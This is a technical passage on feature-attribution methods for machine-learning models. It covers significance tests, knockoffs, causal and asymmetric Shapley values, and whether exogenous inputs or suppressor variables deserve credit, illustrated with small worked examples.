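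The conditional randomisation test redraws the input many times from its distribution given the others and calculates an importance score for each new dataset. If the input is exogenous, the score from the real data is equally likely to have any rank among the scores from the redrawn datasets. The original version refits the model for every redraw. A faster version fits the model once on part of the data and calculates the scores on the rest, which leaves fewer records for each task.

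### Knockoffs and semi-knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an input that has the same relationship to the other inputs but no link of its own to the output. If an input is only a proxy, its knockoff is an equally good proxy, so both should receive similar credit. The method subtracts the knockoff's score from the input's score to get W. For an exogenous input, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.

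This symmetry gives an estimate of the number of false discoveries. To limit the FDR to q, the method selects the inputs with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of inputs with W ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If 20 inputs are above the threshold and one is below its negative, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. This formula makes knockoffs unsuitable for short lists of inputs. With q = 10%, at least ten inputs must exceed the threshold before the method can select any, so it could never select any of the eight inputs in the concrete data.

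Knockoffs are also hard to construct, because swapping any set of inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged. Semi-knockoffs relax this requirement. Reyero Lobo and colleagues create two replacements for the input of interest, one predicted from the other inputs alone and one predicted from the other inputs and the output. They add shuffled errors from these predictions to both. If the input is exogenous, the output adds no information about it beyond the other inputs, and the two replacements are statistically alike. If it is influential, the second replacement tends to be closer to the original, and the model predicts better with it. A paired test compares the model's errors under the two replacements, without setting any data aside.

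The paper's guarantees for samples of any size assume that the analyst knows the two averages used to make the replacements, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. The paper gives theoretical reasons to expect the error control to still hold with estimated averages, but describes part of the argument as a conjecture.

*AICO* (2025), which proposes its own significance test, also compares methods in simulations where the influential features were known. LOCO, the conditional randomisation approach and a conditional permutation test consistently found all of these features, while knockoffs missed several. But LOCO declared unused features significant substantially more often than the other methods did.

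### Why failing to reject proves little

All these tests take exogeneity as the null hypothesis. They control the risk of calling an exogenous input influential, but not the risk of missing an influential one. A test that never rejected the null hypothesis would have a type I error rate of zero but would give no information about the inputs.

Correlation makes the second risk larger. Suppose that Y = 0.3X₁ + ε, where X₁ and the noise both have variance 1, and that an unused X₂ has correlation r with X₁. With 100 observations, we test the coefficient of X₁ in a linear regression on both inputs at the 5% level. Using the normal approximation, we get:

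| Correlation | Chance of detecting X₁ | Margin of error for its coefficient (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | ±0.20 |
| 0.9 | 26% | ±0.45 |
| 0.99 | 7% | ±1.39 |

The test would declare an exogenous input influential 5% of the time. At a correlation of 0.99, it therefore gives almost the same results for the input that produces the output as for one that does not affect the output.

Power falls because the test can use only the part of X₁ that X₂ doesn't predict, which has variance 1 − r². *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same point about LOCO. When we refit a model without an input, correlated inputs substitute for it, so the error hardly rises. Ordinary permutation importance doesn't shrink in this way because it doesn't refit the model.

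A correct failure to reject the null hypothesis can also mislead. In the earlier example with two sensors on a pump, a test should not reject the null hypothesis for either sensor, but the analyst can't discard both sensors.

A confidence interval is more useful than a non-significant test result for showing that an input has little or no effect. If the whole interval lies close to zero, the analyst can rule out a large effect. The interval should be for the coefficient or for normalised LOCO, because the total index is small for any input with a close proxy, even if the model relies heavily on that input. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, matching the precision obtained with uncorrelated inputs would take about 50 times as many observations. Where possible, collecting records in which X₁ and X₂ differ more would achieve that precision with fewer observations.

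## Is it a mistake to credit an exogenous input?

Crediting an exogenous input is a mistake if the credit is meant to show which inputs a model uses. It may be right if the credit is meant to show how the output would change if someone changed the input in the real world, because an input that the model doesn't use can still affect one that it does. We often can't determine whether it does from data on the inputs and the output, so we need causal knowledge, which some attribution methods require the analyst to supply.

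### When the credit should be zero

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants to prune a model and must know which inputs it actually uses, as opposed to proxies for them. If a hospital's model doesn't use a blood test, crediting the test could lead the hospital to keep paying for it.

We can always drop an exogenous input in principle, but holding it constant in the existing program can change the output. In the earlier program x₁·x₂, where X₂ is 1 exactly when X₁ is positive, fixing X₂ at 1 makes the program return a negative number instead of 0 whenever X₁ is negative.

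Auditors may also want an unused input to get zero attribution. If an auditor asks whether a lender's program uses applicants' postcodes, and the program never reads them, the answer is no, however well postcodes predict its decisions. But a zero would mislead an auditor who asks whether the program refuses people in some postcodes more often.

### Grömping's defence of LMG

Grömping defended the credit that LMG gives to regressors with a coefficient of zero. As Coleman describes her argument, such a regressor may still cause another regressor that affects the outcome directly. PMVD gives such a regressor no credit, which amounts to assuming that every cause acts directly.

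For example, suppose a heating bill depends only on how many hours the boiler runs, and insulation reduces those hours. In a regression of the bill on both, insulation has a coefficient of zero, yet adding insulation would lower the bill. Coleman notes that changing a cause of a regressor may take fewer resources than changing the regressor itself, and may be the only option if a direct change is illegal or physically impossible. He therefore recommends LMG for explaining outcomes and choosing interventions, and PMVD for prediction.

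The argument shows that positive credit can be right, but LMG gives the credit even when it is wrong. If we added the number of people wearing gloves to the heating regression, LMG would credit that too, even though handing out gloves would not change anyone's bill. According to Coleman, Grömping prefers to know the full causal structure before intervening. She also warns that an intervention can change the correlations between regressors and so have less effect than the original data suggest.

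Coleman suggests treating an input as an indirect cause if it is important according to an explanatory measure but not a predictive one. The analyst must first reject implausible causal links. Coleman also assumes that the correlations are low enough to avoid confounding, where a common cause makes two variables move together. The conclusion depends mostly on these assumptions, as a small example shows.

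### Three causal graphs with the same data

Let Y = X₁, and let both inputs be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. At least three causal stories fit:

- X₂ causes X₁, with X₁ = 0.8X₂ + 0.6U.
- X₁ causes X₂, with X₂ = 0.8X₁ + 0.6U.
- A third variable Z causes both, with X₁ = 0.894Z + 0.447U₁ and X₂ = 0.894Z + 0.447U₂.

Z and the U's are independent standard normal variables. All three stories give the same joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Y, so we couldn't distinguish them with any number of records. But raising X₂ by 1 raises Y by 0.8 in the first story and doesn't change Y in the other two.

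| Credit for X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | X₁ causes X₂ | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Y if we raise X₂ by 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| PME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP at x₂ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal Shapley value at x₂ = 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value at x₂ = 1, causes first | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Shapley effects, conditional SHAP and PME depend only on the program and the joint distribution, so each gives the same result in all three columns. In every column, an explanatory measure such as LMG would credit X₂ and a predictive one such as PMVD would not. Coleman's comparison would therefore suggest an indirect cause even where there is none.

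The Shapley effect is strange even in the first column, where Grömping's defence applies. If we held X₂ constant there, the variance of Y would fall from 1 to 0.36, so variation in X₂ is responsible for 64% of the variance. X₂'s Shapley effect is half of that, 32%.

### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* changes the value function to

v(A) = E[G(X) | do(X_A = x_A)].

The "do" means that someone sets the inputs in A to these values and the other inputs respond according to the causal graph. Conditional SHAP instead averages over cases where the inputs in A happen to have these values.

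If X₂ causes X₁, setting X₂ to 1 raises the average of X₁ to 0.8. X₂ adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when X₁ is already set, for an average of 0.4. In the other two graphs, setting X₂ does not change X₁, so X₂ adds nothing in either order.

The credit splits into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average output when we put the input's value into the program and keep the distribution of the other absent inputs fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the input's value. An input that doesn't appear in the program has no direct effect, so all of the 0.4 is indirect. Marginal SHAP always keeps the distribution fixed, so it contains only direct effects.

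The two effects can also cancel. The cook's scale shows the weight of the flour plus the bowl, and a program subtracts the bowl's weight from the reading. Suppose the bowl is 100 grams heavier than average. If we set the bowl's weight first, the direct effect is −100 grams, because the program subtracts more, and the indirect effect is +100 grams, because a heavier bowl raises the reading. If we set the reading first, only the direct effect remains. Averaged over both orders, the direct effect is −100 grams and the indirect effect is +50 grams, so the bowl's causal Shapley value is −50 grams.

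*Causal Shapley Values* argues that people expect explanations to include indirect effects. In its main test, an ensemble of decision trees predicted bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date, season and weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals each day. Marginal SHAP explained both predictions similarly, mostly by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values, which treated season as a cause of the weather, credited both season and temperature and explained the two days differently. This fits how people talk about the weather, though the paper leaves it to future user studies to confirm that practitioners find such explanations helpful.

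The new value function doesn't remove the problem of impossible inputs. Suppose X₂ causes X₁, the program computes x₁·x₂, and X₂ is again 1 exactly when X₁ is positive. Setting X₁ to 1 by hand doesn't change its cause, so X₂ is still 0 half the time, even though X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 never occur together in the data. The programs x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, 0) agree on every possible input, but at (1, 1) the causal Shapley value of X₂ is 0.45 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so part of the credit depends on how the program is written.

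### Asymmetric Shapley values

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) kept conditional averages but changed the weights on the orders in which inputs arrive. They usually allow only orders that put known causes before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three.

When Y = X₁, X₂ receives the whole 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if X₁ comes first. If the inputs share a common cause, neither has to precede the other, so both orders count and X₂ receives 0.4, as under conditional SHAP. *Causal Shapley Values* criticises this result because changing X₂ would not change the output. Combining the "do" averages with the restricted orders would give X₂ 0.8, 0 and 0 in the three graphs respectively, which matches the effect of raising X₂ by 1.

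Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse order, which puts effects before their causes to favour immediate causes over distant ones. This would be a poor choice in our example when X₁ causes X₂, because X₂ would come first and receive 0.8 although it has no influence on the output.

One test of asymmetric Shapley values used census data and a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The ordering put causes first, so age, sex, native country and race came before marital status, education, occupation and the other inputs. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later inputs. An analyst who looked only at the model's direct use of sex would miss this indirect contribution.

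For questions about fairness, they sometimes want the opposite order. They simulated college admissions in which men and women applied to different departments, one of them more competitive. In the first dataset, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the second, men also benefited more often from referrals that the data didn't record. Frye and colleagues regard the choice of department as a legitimate influence, so they placed it before gender. Gender then received no credit in the first dataset and positive credit in the second. (The formula in their appendix makes the department that most women choose the easier one, which contradicts the admission rates in the text, but the test doesn't depend on this.)

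The developer can also put an input last to decide whether to drop it. When credit is a share of variance, an input placed last receives its total Sobol index, which is 0 for X₂ in Y = X₁. Frye and colleagues proved a similar result for accuracy, that the credits of a group placed last add up to the accuracy the model would lose without that group.

They checked this on a neural network that recognised epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings of 178 measurements each. With the measurements ordered by time, the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten. The running total of the asymmetric values closely matched the accuracy of separate models trained on only the first part of each recording. So the later measurements were close to redundant, which the ordinary Shapley values did not show.

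### When the assumed graph is wrong

If an analyst assumes that X₂ causes X₁ when in fact X₁ causes X₂, the causal Shapley value of X₂ at x₂ = 1 is 0.4 instead of 0. The credits still add up to the prediction minus the average, as they do for any assumed graph, and both graphs fit the data equally well. The analyst would discover the mistake only by changing X₂ and seeing that nothing happens.

With the *shapr* software, the user must sort the inputs into groups and put the groups in causal order, but need not specify a full graph. For causal Shapley values, the user must also say whether the inputs within each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another.

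That second choice can determine which of the two rival methods an analyst gets, even if the analyst specifies no causal order. *Causal Shapley Values* proves that when all the inputs are in one group, the result is marginal SHAP if they have a hidden common cause and conditional SHAP if they affect one another. In Y = X₁, the credit for X₂ at x₂ = 1 would be 0 under marginal SHAP and 0.4 under conditional SHAP.

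Asymmetric values can also change when we assume a causal link with zero effect. Take two independent fair coins, each scored 0 or 1, and a program that returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When both coins are 0, the output is half a point below its average, and each coin receives −1/4. If we assume that the first coin causes the second with zero effect, the asymmetric values become 0 and −1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at −1/4 each. This jump requires an interaction between the inputs. In Y = X₁, which has no interaction, the asymmetric credit for X₂ shrinks smoothly to zero as the correlation does.

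Frye and colleagues advise users to include only causal relationships that an expert in the field has verified. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover cases where experts disagree. In those cases, it seems better to report the credits under each plausible graph.

Even with the right graph of the inputs, we learn only how the program's output would respond to changes in them. Haufe and colleagues point out that a program may predict a medical condition from a symptom. Treating the symptom would change the prediction but might not change the condition. They also cite Karimi and colleagues, who showed that recommending actions that would change a decision generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model behind the data.

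### Should a suppressor receive credit?

Haufe and colleagues object to crediting some inputs even though the model uses them. They propose the statistical association property (SAP), under which an attribution method may give an input non-zero importance only if the input is statistically associated with the target. The target is the real outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as whether a patient has a disease.

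A suppressor has no such association. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to determine whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high, but under the SAP, age must get an attribution of zero.

Their reason is that people misread the credit. A doctor who sees age credited may conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease, or may dismiss a good model because age is known to be irrelevant. A researcher looking for causes might study age next. In a hiring model, a large credit for gender doesn't by itself show whether the model favours one gender or is removing a gender bias from another input, such as a test score.

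Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in a small classification problem. The class is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₁ is the class plus normal noise, and X₂ is a second noise variable that is correlated with the first but independent of the class. In one of their settings, the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, the best linear rule is then approximately

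0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂,

so the suppressor has the larger weight. The gradient equals these weights, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, gives credits proportional to them. Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP also credit X₂. According to their formulas, permutation importance is 1.91 for X₁ and 0.51 for X₂.

A few methods gave X₂ exactly zero. One, Pattern, uses the covariance between an input and the model's output. Another, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), is the standard deviation of the average output given the input. Squaring FIRM and dividing by the output variance gives the closed Sobol index, so a zero for a suppressor is expected.

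But these methods also credit proxies. In the model that returns a child's height, Pattern and FIRM both give age a score of 0.8, although the model doesn't use age. In the height-for-age model, where age is a suppressor, they give it a score of 0. The total Sobol index for age is 0 in the first model and 0.64 in the second. Which scores are right depends on whether attribution should measure an input's association with the output or the model's use of the input.

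Wilming and colleagues also report that a Shapley value based on R² is zero for X₂, but only if it keeps the full model's weights when inputs are missing. LMG instead refits the regression for every group of inputs, and in this example it would give X₂ 11% of the outcome's variance.

### The experiments

Researchers can also use the property to test attribution methods on data where they know the right answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important input as one with a statistical relation to the target and uses this definition to generate such data. Wilming and colleagues report that most methods highlighted the suppressors in earlier experiments of this kind, on a problem with 64 inputs. Haufe and colleagues describe later benchmarks that use images, text and brain scans with artificial lesions.

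These experiments show that the methods break the SAP, as the formulas already lead us to expect for linear models. They can't show that breaking it is an error, because the benchmark defines any credit for a suppressor as wrong. Other tests would give the opposite result, such as the common one that removes the inputs a method ranks highly and checks whether the model gets worse. In the two-input problem, the best rule is right 97% of the time with both inputs and 87% with X₁ alone, so a method that credits X₂ would pass this test. If a developer dropped X₂ because it got zero credit, the best remaining rule would make about four times as many errors.

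Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only linear data and that real suppressors may not always be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. The second limitation is a problem for the SAP because the property doesn't limit the credit given to an input that has any association with the target, however weak. A method could satisfy the SAP and still rank a suppressor whose correlation with the target is 0.01 above every other input.

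### Which demands conflict

A measure can satisfy both the SAP and the exclusion property by crediting only inputs that the model uses and that are associated with the target. One way is to multiply each input's closed index by its total index. Proxies and suppressors would then both get zero.

The SAP conflicts with the inclusion property, which requires credit for every regressor with a non-zero coefficient, and with an axiom called sensitivity, which Haufe and colleagues attribute to the inventors of Integrated Gradients. If changing one input from its reference value changes the prediction, sensitivity requires that input to get credit. In the flour program, changing the bowl's weight while keeping the reading fixed changes the result, so sensitivity requires credit for the bowl, but the SAP forbids it. Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as useful sanity checks that don't settle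 whether an explanation is correct.

The SAP also conflicts with efficiency. In the program that returns 1 if two fair coins differ, neither coin alone has any association with the output. If the program predicts its target perfectly, the SAP requires zero attribution for both coins, so neither gets credit for a prediction that the two together determine completely. Haufe and colleagues mention discovering complex interactions between genes as one of the hopes for explanation methods, but the SAP would hide a pure interaction of this kind if we applied it to one gene at a time. To show the interaction, we would have to give credit to pairs or larger groups of inputs.
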